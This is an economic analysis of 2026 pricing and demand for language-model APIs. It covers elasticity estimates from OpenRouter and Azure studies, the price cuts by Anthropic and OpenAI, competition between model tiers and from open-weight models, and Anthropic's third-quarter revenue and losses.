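Suppose users have 1,000 tasks, and the amount they would pay per point of quality is spread evenly across the tasks from zero to $1. The top model has 10 points and costs $3 a task, and the cheap one has 6 points and costs $1. The top model costs 50 cents more for each extra point, so users choose it for the 500 tasks where they would pay more than that. They choose the cheap model for another 333. They use neither for the remaining 167, where the cheap model's quality is worth less than $1 to them. The table shows how these numbers change as the cheap model improves and both prices stay the same.

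| Cheap model's quality | Price of an extra point | Tasks for the top model | Top seller's revenue | Elasticity for the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $0.50 | 500 | $1,500 | 1.5 |
| 7 | $0.67 | 333 | $1,000 | 3 |
| 7.5 | $0.80 | 200 | $600 | 6 |
| 8 | $1.00 | 0 | $0 | – |

If the cheap model reaches 8 points and stays at $1, the top seller loses every customer even though its own price and model haven't changed. Its best price is then $1.50, half the current one, which brings in 750 tasks and $1,125. To earn more, it has to improve its model. The last column also shows that demand for the top model becomes more sensitive to price as the cheap one catches up, so elasticity isn't a fixed property of a model.

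Something similar happened to Fable 5. On Cursor's coding test, Opus 5 came within half a point of Fable's score and cost about $9 less per task, so a buyer would have to value each additional solved task at $1,800 or more to prefer Fable.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes tokens in these terms, as goods ranked by quality, with prices spanning two orders of magnitude. A single ranking is a simplification, though, because some programmers prefer Claude's way of working and some companies won't send code to certain hosts at any price.

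### Switching between hosts of the same model

The most detailed academic study of the market is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It combines prices and token counts from OpenRouter up to December 2025 with daily records of individual firms' usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. It measures model quality using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

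At equal measured intelligence, open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones, or 87 per cent less in the regression that adjusts for other features. In the Mussa–Rosen model, a product of equal quality at a tenth of the price would take the whole market. But open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, and fell back to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the intelligence index may miss differences in ability, or that buyers value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or thinner support.

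Programming tokens came from models with an average intelligence score of 0.51 on the study's scale, the highest of any kind of use, compared with 0.32 for translation. The study describes programming as relying on models close to the frontier. But the best model available scored above 0.7, so the programming average was less than three quarters of the top score.

More than half of firms on Azure used only one model in a given month. Most of the others still put over 90 per cent of their tokens through one model, which the study interprets as experimentation. Azure sold no Anthropic models at the time, so the data would overstate the loyalty of a firm that bought Claude elsewhere. Still, a firm that has settled on one model probably won't react to a small price change until something makes it reconsider.

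New models mostly took customers from their predecessors. In early 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew, while use of rival models barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1, both cheap and fast, seemed to add new use without taking much from other models.

To estimate elasticity, the researchers needed prices to vary while quality stayed the same. Closed models cost nearly the same wherever they are sold, so the estimates cover only open-weight models that several hosts offer at different prices. The researchers compared 32,539 daily records in three ways.

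| What the comparison allows for | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and differences between models | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model's demand on each day, and lasting differences between hosts | 1.11 | 0.22 |

*Daily tokens against input price, Demirer and colleagues, shown without the minus sign.*

The estimate in the top row is too low because good models cost more and also attract more use, which hides some of the effect of price. At an elasticity of 1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells about 12 per cent more tokens and earns about the same as before. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so we can't tell from the data whether the cut would raise or lower the host's revenue.

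An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly small for identical models. Hosts also differ in speed, reliability and how they handle customers' data, so not everyone uses the cheapest one. Some of the response to price is automatic, because customers can let OpenRouter pick the host, and its program takes price into account.

A cheap host wins much of its extra business from other hosts, so total demand must respond less to price than demand for one host does. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect lower prices to reduce total spending in the short run. They leave open that demand could respond more over the years, as firms find new uses.

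A later version of the working paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026. Its abstract relies only on OpenRouter data and gives no elasticity, so the estimates above still come from the working paper, which describes them as preliminary. The newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes the published article as saying that firms used falling prices to buy better models, which kept the average price per token fairly stable. That was true of 2025, but in 2026 OpenRouter's average price fell by more than 80 per cent.

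### Comparing models of different quality

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same month by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave a very different estimate. It used OpenRouter's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens, running to November 2025, and fitted a line to each model's total use against the average price its customers paid. Models that cost 10 per cent less had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07.

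The points are widely scattered around that line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, 38 times as much as the small open-weight model Qwen 2 7B Instruct, but handled about 9,000 times as many tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 15 cents per million and handled about two thirds as many tokens as Claude.

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is relatively inelastic and that makers of closed models keep their pricing power for important work. The line can't support the second conclusion. In the invented example above, the top model starts with 500 tasks at $3 and the cheap one starts with 333 tasks at $1, so a line through the two points would suggest that a higher price increases use. Yet if the top seller raised its price by 10 per cent, it would lose 15 per cent of its tasks.

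The two studies are therefore compatible. Demirer and colleagues compare sellers of the same model, so their estimate measures how readily customers switch when only the seller and price differ. Aubakirova and colleagues compare different models, and the expensive ones are generally better, which offsets most of the effect of price. The same distortion appears on a smaller scale in the top row of the Demirer table, where ignoring differences between models halves the estimate. Fable's price could have a large or small effect on its sales, and either would be consistent with both studies.

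### What happens when closed models change price?

The direct way to measure how demand for Fable responds to price would be to see what happens when its price changes and everything else stays the same, but closed models rarely change price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded list prices daily for 90 days up to 19 November. Of 732 changes, 97 per cent were on open-weight models, and only 6 per cent of closed models changed price. Anthropic and OpenAI tend to change prices when they release a new model, so price and quality change together.

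*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, avoids this problem by grouping each company's models into flagship, balanced and value classes. A group's average price can change even when no model's price does, because new models join and customers switch between models. Over 27 weeks to February 2026, the average elasticity across 20 groups was 0.78. It rises to 1.10 under the assumption of a smaller market outside OpenRouter, so this method also leaves it unclear whether a price cut raises revenue.

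Lisk has firmer evidence on which models customers switch to. When one group of closed models raised its price by 10 per cent, use of another closed group rose by about 1.3 per cent and use of an open-weight group by less than 0.1 per cent. On that evidence, Opus competed mostly with GPT and Gemini, and hardly at all with DeepSeek. But open-weight models had only a quarter of the tokens in Lisk's sample. By November 2026 they had more than three quarters of OpenRouter's total, so they may well compete more with closed models than they did then.

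*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a larger study released on 2 December, followed individual model versions on OpenRouter and estimated a price elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical one. Quality had a far stronger effect. A lead of one standard deviation in measured capability multiplied a version's share of tokens by about 15. If both estimates are right, a seller without that lead would have to charge about a fiftieth of the price to win the same share.

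An elasticity of 0.7 is hard to reconcile with how sellers behave. At that level, raising the price by 10 per cent would lose between 6 and 7 per cent of tokens, raise revenue by about 3 per cent and cut the computing bill, so every seller ought to raise prices. Zhang and colleagues note that profitable pricing rules out a value below 1. They also warn that their estimate is too low if expensive models have advantages missing from their data, which seems likely. Sellers may also be holding prices down to win customers.

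The same records fit the invented table well. A leading version's share of OpenRouter's revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period, usually with no change in its price. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss.

The closest thing to a price experiment came last summer, when OpenAI offered large discounts on its two cheaper models from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra, the middle model, rose 5.6-fold, and use of Luna, the cheapest, rose 13.8-fold. These figures are hard to convert into elasticities because the models were under three weeks old and their use was probably growing anyway. Three days into the offer, OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by about 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6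 prices* (2026) reported.

OpenAI kept its flagship, Sol, at list price while it discounted its cheaper models, and use of Sol rose 1.1-fold. If Sol's customers had been close to indifferent between it and the cheaper models, many should have switched during the discount. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs. This suggests that cheap models compete mainly with other cheap models, at least over three weeks, though rapid growth in total use could have hidden some switching away from Sol.

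### Do cheaper tokens raise total spending?

Many commentators think that when tokens get cheaper, usage grows so much that total spending rises. They cite the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action".

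The paradox holds only if elasticity across the whole market is above 1. Rising spending and falling prices don't establish that, because demand can grow for other reasons. In 2026 the obvious one is better coding agents, which might have spread just as fast at last year's prices.

Paid token use rose 79 per cent from October to November, while the average price fell 39 per cent and spending rose 8 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The article doesn't name a source. It also gives monthly GPU rents and memory-chip prices, so the numbers may come from an analyst's market roundup. The token data could plausibly come from OpenRouter, where one of the two models mentioned, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, is the most used, but the article doesn't confirm this.

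The estimated elasticity depends on how token use would have changed if prices had stayed at October's level. If token use would have stayed the same, dividing its change by the change in price gives an elasticity of 1.18. Both changes are measured in logarithms, which treat rises and falls evenly. The table shows the elasticity that the same figures imply under other assumptions.

| Growth in use if prices had not changed | Implied elasticity |
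|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| 20 per cent | 0.81 |
| 40 per cent | 0.50 |
| 79 per cent | 0 |

OpenRouter's weekly volume grew by an average of 38 per cent a month over the past year, so growth of 40 per cent in a month is only slightly above average. Some of the growth over the year was itself a response to lower prices, but it is hard to tell how much.

A change in the mix of models can also lower the average price. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens in October, 31 million on Opus 5.5 at 59 cents per million and 69 million on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 at 2 cents per million. These are the average prices that OpenRouter's customers paid this autumn, and the bill is $19.67. In November the company starts a new project that uses another 79 million DeepSeek tokens, which cost $1.58. Its token use rises 79 per cent, its spending rises 8 per cent and its average price falls about 40 per cent.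 These changes almost exactly match the November figures, although both prices are unchanged and the company uses Opus as much as before.

List prices on OpenRouter suggest that the mix mattered. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) found that 83 per cent of 374 paid models kept the same price all month, and that the rest had 129 cuts and 123 rises. These counts weight all models equally, however popular they are, so they can't show how much of the 39 per cent came from the mix. Over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues find that models already on sale rarely get cheaper. The price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 per cent a year because new models offer more for the money and buyers move to them.

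OpenRouter publishes an elasticity measure, which EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports as 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. If 5.5 measured how buyers respond to price, a 10 per cent price cut would have raised use by nearly 80 per cent. More likely, agents were spreading quickly in the spring, when prices had fallen only a little, and prices fell faster later in the year.

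The measure is still useful for comparing use with spending. In the latest four weeks, paid tokens rose 39 per cent while spending stayed flat, so lower prices roughly offset the extra use. These figures cover only purchases through OpenRouter, not subscriptions or direct sales by the labs.

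## How have sellers of top-tier models responded, and what has it done to their revenue?

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded most visibly by charging less. Between the end of July and November 2026, prices fell on most of the models they sell for coding. Both companies also gave customers reasons other than price to stay.

### The price moves of 2026

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms the July cuts in the table, and Willison (2026) quotes the company's earlier prices. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the decision on Sonnet 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports the cheaper cache reads on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic lists the price of Fable 5.2 on its product page.

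| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 |
| August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 planned for September | stays at $2 / $10 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, after Fable 5 | $10 / $50, cache reads $1.00 | $10 / $50, cache reads $0.25 |
| By late September | GPT-6.1 Sol, after GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
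| Autumn | Claude Opus 5.5, after Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, after Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50, cache reads $0.25 | $8 / $40, cache reads $0.20 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, after GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

*US dollars per million input / output tokens.*

Only the two price cuts of 30 July applied to models already on sale. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30 that day and introduced the lower price with Sol's successors.

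OpenAI's highest price has risen since July, when its flagship, Sol, cost $5 for input and $30 for output. Astra replaced Sol as the top model in September, at $10 and $50. Even after November's cut, OpenAI's most expensive model costs 60 per cent more for input than Sol did in July. The company now also sells cheaper models than it did then.

Buyers never paid Sonnet 5's planned price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis found that a Sonnet task cost $2.29. If it used the planned price, customers on the introductory price would have paid about $1.53, less than the $2.00 for Opus 4.8. The best-known case of a cheaper model costing more per task may therefore not have affected what any customer paid.

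OpenAI credits its July price cuts to more efficient computing, achieved partly by Sol. Under human direction, Sol rewrote the low-level code that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20 per cent, and ran experiments that made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. If those gains are independent, they lower costs by about 30 per cent. That would cover Terra's cut but not Luna's 80 per cent, so either other improvements mattered more for Luna or OpenAI accepted a much thinner margin. The timing also suggests that lower costs weren't the only reason, because OpenAI cut prices three weeks after launch, and Axios noted that such cuts often come months after.

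### Selling against your own cheaper model

In May, Ara Kharazian of Ramp wrote that Anthropic had an incentive to steer businesses towards expensive models even where cheaper ones would do, because it earns more when they spend more on tokens (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). Two months later Anthropic released Opus 5, which nearly matched Fable 5 on coding at half the price. Opus 5 could therefore take sales from Fable 5, an effect economists call cannibalisation.

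In an invented example, a company sells a top model for $4 a task and a cheaper one for $2. Each day, 100 buyers use the top model for one hard task each, and 300 use the cheaper one for one routine task each. The company could now release a much better $2 model, but 60 of the top model's buyers would switch to it. A rival may also release a strong $2 model, and if the company still has only its old one at that price, 100 of the routine buyers will leave.

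| Situation | Buyers of the top model | Buyers of the cheaper model | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, old cheaper model | 100 | 300 | $1,000 |
| No rival, better cheaper model | 40 | 360 | $880 |
| Rival, old cheaper model | 100 | 200 | $800 |
| Rival, better cheaper model | 40 | 360 | $880 |

Without a rival, the company should hold the better model back. With one, it should release it, although sales of the top model fall by 60 per cent. If *k* buyers stay because of the release and *d* buyers move down from the top model, revenue rises when

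*k* × *p* > *d* × (*P* − *p*)

where *P* and *p* are the two prices. When the cheaper model costs half as much, as Opus 5 did, this reduces to *k* > *d*. Each customer who stays makes up for one who moves down.

A shortage of chips makes the decision easier. If the cheaper model is half the price and needs half as much computing per task, it brings in the same revenue per chip, and every buyer who switches to it frees capacity that the company can sell to someone else. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter and rented extra at high prices, so it probably lost less money when a customer moved from Fable to Opus than the price difference suggests.

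The overlap grew in the autumn, when for some weeks Anthropic's top-tier model, Fable 5.1, cost more than Opus 5.5 and did worse on most tests in the company's published results. Opus 5.5 was on sale by October at 40 per cent of Fable 5.1's input and output prices. In the results Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on ten of the eleven tests that list both, and the two split the eleventh.

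Fable 5.2 moved back ahead of Opus 5.5 in November, but its lead varied by test. It scored 49.1 per cent to Opus's 45.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, and 41.3 per cent to 21.3 on the Remote Labor Index, which is built from freelance projects. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable as for Opus on both kinds of work, so the premium looks much easier to justify outside ordinary programming.

### Do open-weight models set a ceiling on prices?

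Open-weight models account for about 1 per cent of the business spending that Ramp records. In December, Kharazian argued that they matter far more than that because they limit what the large labs can charge, as low-cost airlines do to big carriers. A carrier that competes with a budget airline on a route has to lower many of its fares, even for passengers who would never have flown with the rival. A budget airline can therefore bring down prices with few customers of its own.

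Sellers can charge more than the price of open-weight models because many customers will pay extra for a better model. If Kharazian is right, price cuts should be largest on cheap models, where the extra quality is worth little, and small on top-tier models.

The cuts of 30 July fit this well. OpenAI took 80 per cent off its cheapest model, 20 per cent off the middle one and nothing off the flagship, just after open-weight models had passed a third of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. Roytburg reports that in September OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Kharazian had predicted in July, before nearly all of the price changes in the table, that American labs would respond competitively to Chinese models.

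Anthropic dropped its planned price increase for Sonnet 5 less than two weeks after OpenAI's price cuts. Anthropic gave no reason, though The Stack mentions tight corporate budgets and competition from open-weight models as background. The timing fits a response to OpenAI at least as well as a response to DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The timing of price changes for the top models suggests that the two labs were competing with each other. OpenAI launched Astra in September at exactly Fable's input and output prices, and in November both companies moved to $8 for input and $40 for output. A price ceiling set by open-weight models wouldn't explain why the prices matched twice, and those models remained far behind Fable on long tasks. Opus and Sol probably did more than any open-weight model to limit the prices of Fable and Astra.

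In July, 6.1 per cent of businesses using AI bought from platforms that host open-weight models, up 0.2 points in a month, and Ramp saw little effect on spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. This small share can't settle the question, because it could mean that the labs cut prices in time to keep their customers or that businesses didn't want the models. The dates are better evidence. They support Kharazian's argument in the case of models like Luna and Terra, but give it little support in the case of Fable.

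### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November in an update to the filing for its planned stock market listing. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent.

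According to the filing quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without that loss, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth 52 per cent, so lower prices explain about five percentage points of a slowdown of nearly 100 points.

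Price reductions look more important in dollars. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, and the $600 million in reductions equals about two fifths of the $1.4 billion difference. This comparison favors the price explanation because it assumes that there were no such reductions in the second quarter.

The estimate appears to count the lower prices on what customers bought but not the revenue lost when customers moved from Fable to Opus. It also omits revenue from any extra use that the lower prices encouraged. If elasticity is near 1, as some estimates for other models suggest, that extra use recovered most of the $600 million. The third quarter included only one month of Fable 5.1's cheaper cache reads and none of Fable 5.2's lower prices, so the price cuts probably cost more in the fourth.

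In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slow quarter mostly to factors other than price. He cites Fable's data-retention rule, widespread dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and notes claims that AI use dips in summer. Astra went on sale in September, so it can only have affected the last few weeks of the quarter. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. According to Kharazian, Ramp's customers spent 5.5 per cent more on Anthropic in November than in October. That rate would compound to about 17 per cent over a quarter, much less than 47 per cent, though November included the Thanksgiving holiday.

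### Why Anthropic made a loss

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Costs rose by about $6.9 billion in the same three months, so the price cuts don't seem to be the main cause, even though $600 million of extra revenue would have wiped out the loss. The company attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations, which alone was more than three times the loss.

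Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charge and is a better measure of the business, fell from 19 to 15 per cent of revenue. Adding back $600 million would raise it to about 18 per cent, so lower prices could explain most of the fall if customers would have bought just as much at the old prices.

The expensive computing could explain as much or more. The filing describes short-term capacity as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, but doesn't give the difference. If it cost, hypothetically, 25% more, Anthropic would have paid an extra $1 billion for its $5 billion of short contracts, which is more than it lost to price cuts. The two causes are also connected, because lower prices bring in more use, and Anthropic had too few chips that quarter, so it had to serve some of that use on its most expensive capacity.

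Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares, so the loss has almost nothing to do with selling models.

### OpenAI's figures are thinner

OpenAI has not published comparable quarterly accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion that year and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 exceeded OpenAI's for all of 2025.

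Friar said in September that OpenAI's enterprise revenue grew 32 per cent from June to July. This coincided with the launch of GPT-5.6, and the price cuts to Luna and Terra didn't take effect until 30 July, so the growth can't show whether lower prices raised revenue.

In Ramp's data for the weeks after the cuts, from 1 August to early September, the average price businesses paid fell 38 per cent at OpenAI, to 48 cents per million tokens, and 22 per cent at Anthropic. To earn the same revenue, OpenAI would have needed to sell 61 per cent more tokens and Anthropic 28 per cent more. Kharazian told Roytburg that OpenAI was taking a growing share of tokens by charging less, and that Anthropic probably still had some power to charge more but was losing it.

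The positions had changed by November, when Ramp's customers spent 6.2 per cent less on OpenAI than in October and more on Anthropic. Both companies had just released cheaper flagships, so price alone probably does not explain the difference. Use of OpenAI's models may still have risen, because the new ones cost less per token.

### Other ways to keep customers

Anthropic's growth depends heavily on its existing customers. In its filing, the company reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning these customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, had estimated 140 per cent in June, with an upper bound of 170. When spending grows that fast, losing a customer costs Anthropic far more than the amount that customer currently pays.

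Businesses had complaints about Fable besides its price, and the September release addressed some of them. Anthropic told Axios that Fable 5.1's safety filters would step in 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions.

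Anthropic also designed a way to monitor misuse while customers keep their prompts in their own cloud storage. According to Forkast, it worked with more than 100 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and Citi, and offers the feature for free. Forkast sees this as a way to make it hard for regulated companies to leave, which seems overstated because customers can easily move data from their own storage, though a bank would have to repeat its legal and security reviews for a new supplier. The feature also doesn't address cost, which was why Citi had switched off two Opus models for its staff in June.

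Sellers also keep customers through their coding tools, because a Claude or ChatGPT subscription covers only the seller's own models. OpenAI strengthened this tie in July by making Terra and Luna use fewer credits in Codex, so programmers could save money without leaving OpenAI. The tie is much weaker for companies that pay by the token, since they can run Claude Code on almost any model.

Both companies also charge double for a faster mode, so they can lower the standard price while still charging more to customers in a hurry.

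Friar would like to go further and charge enterprise customers for completed work instead of tokens. The seller would then choose the model, pay for failed attempts and keep any savings from using a cheaper one. A customer who pays $5 for a finished bug fix has no reason to care whether Astra or Luna wrote it, so it would be much harder to see whether top-tier models win paying users.

### Buyers outside engineering

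In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that coding supplied over 70 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue. In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) expected cybersecurity to grow next, followed by general office work. Spending has plenty of room to grow, since they estimated that the median Fortune 500 company spent well below $100 per employee on AI a year.

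New buyers may not want top-tier models, though. Customer support, the fastest-growing use in Ramp's records, runs mostly on fast, cheap models. Security teams would have good reason to buy the best, but Fable's safety filters hinder their work unless they get approval for wider access. Some companies that Huang and colleagues interviewed were also limiting their existing use of top-tier models. An aerospace manufacturer had turned off Opus 4.8 as unnecessary, and a travel company with 800 engineers had changed its default from Opus to Sonnet.

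Huang and colleagues nevertheless saw no material risk to AI budgets in the second half of the year, and expected the labs to keep adding business revenue at the current monthly rate. The dollar increase in Anthropic's total revenue was about a fifth smaller in the third quarter than in the second, so the forecast looks somewhat optimistic.

Fable has a better chance of winning paying users in finance, science and engineering design, which Anthropic now promotes alongside coding. Fable 5.2 scored 16 points higher than Opus 5.5 on a test of scientific research. On business workflows, it scored nine points higher than Opus but lower than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which costs half as much.

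### Who pays for training a top-tier model?

A lab pays to train a model before it can earn anything from it. The argument is that if customers then prefer cheaper models, the lab never recovers that money. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) linked reports that customers were choosing cheaper models to doubts about Anthropic's spending.

Top-tier models are hard to pay for because they don't stay on top for long. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest model for only ten weeks. At its third-quarter rate, the company took in about $12.9 billion in that time. If Fable's share was 11.4 per cent, as in Ramp's early figures, it brought in about $1.5 billion. If half of that was left after the cost of running the model, and training cost $2 billion (both invented figures), Fable's sales would repay about $740 million, or a little over a third of the training cost.

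The other models would have left about $5.7 billion after running costs, and the $1.3 billion shortfall is 22 per cent of that. On these numbers, training the top model pays only if more than a fifth of what the cheaper models earn depends on it. The required share would be lower if training cost less or its results carried over to several versions.

Some evidence suggests that cheaper models benefit from expensive ones. Sol's work on OpenAI's computing code helped pay for price cuts on Luna and Terra. OpenAI also suggests that customers use Sol to plan a change and Luna to write it, so selling the expensive model can help sell the cheap one. A lab can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. According to Forkast, Anthropic has made it harder for outsiders to do this with Claude, which suggests that Anthropic considers the answers valuable. A lab can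 also sell the same underlying model in more than one market, as with Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

None of this measures how much worse Opus or Luna would be without a bigger model above them. Chinese developers sell good cheap models without a top-tier model at Fable's level, which suggests that smaller models depend only partly on bigger ones, unless the Chinese models learned from the American ones. In that case, competitors benefit from a top model they didn't pay to train and can undercut the lab that did. Roytburg describes tokens as starting to sell like salt or wheat. If that continues, competition will push prices towards the cost of running a model and leave little to repay training, whichever model the revenue is credited to.

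Anthropic can cover its costs with the combined sales of all its models. Its total sales nearly did so in the third quarter, and would have exceeded costs by about $1.4 billion without the donation charge. Fable could therefore have a small share of sales without threatening the company, as long as Opus and Sonnet kept selling. OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025, when it lost $1.60 for every dollar it took in.

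Anthropic still needs to grow, however, because it has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If prices per token keep falling, the company will have to sell far more tokens to meet those bills, and most of those tokens may have to come from models cheaper than Fable.
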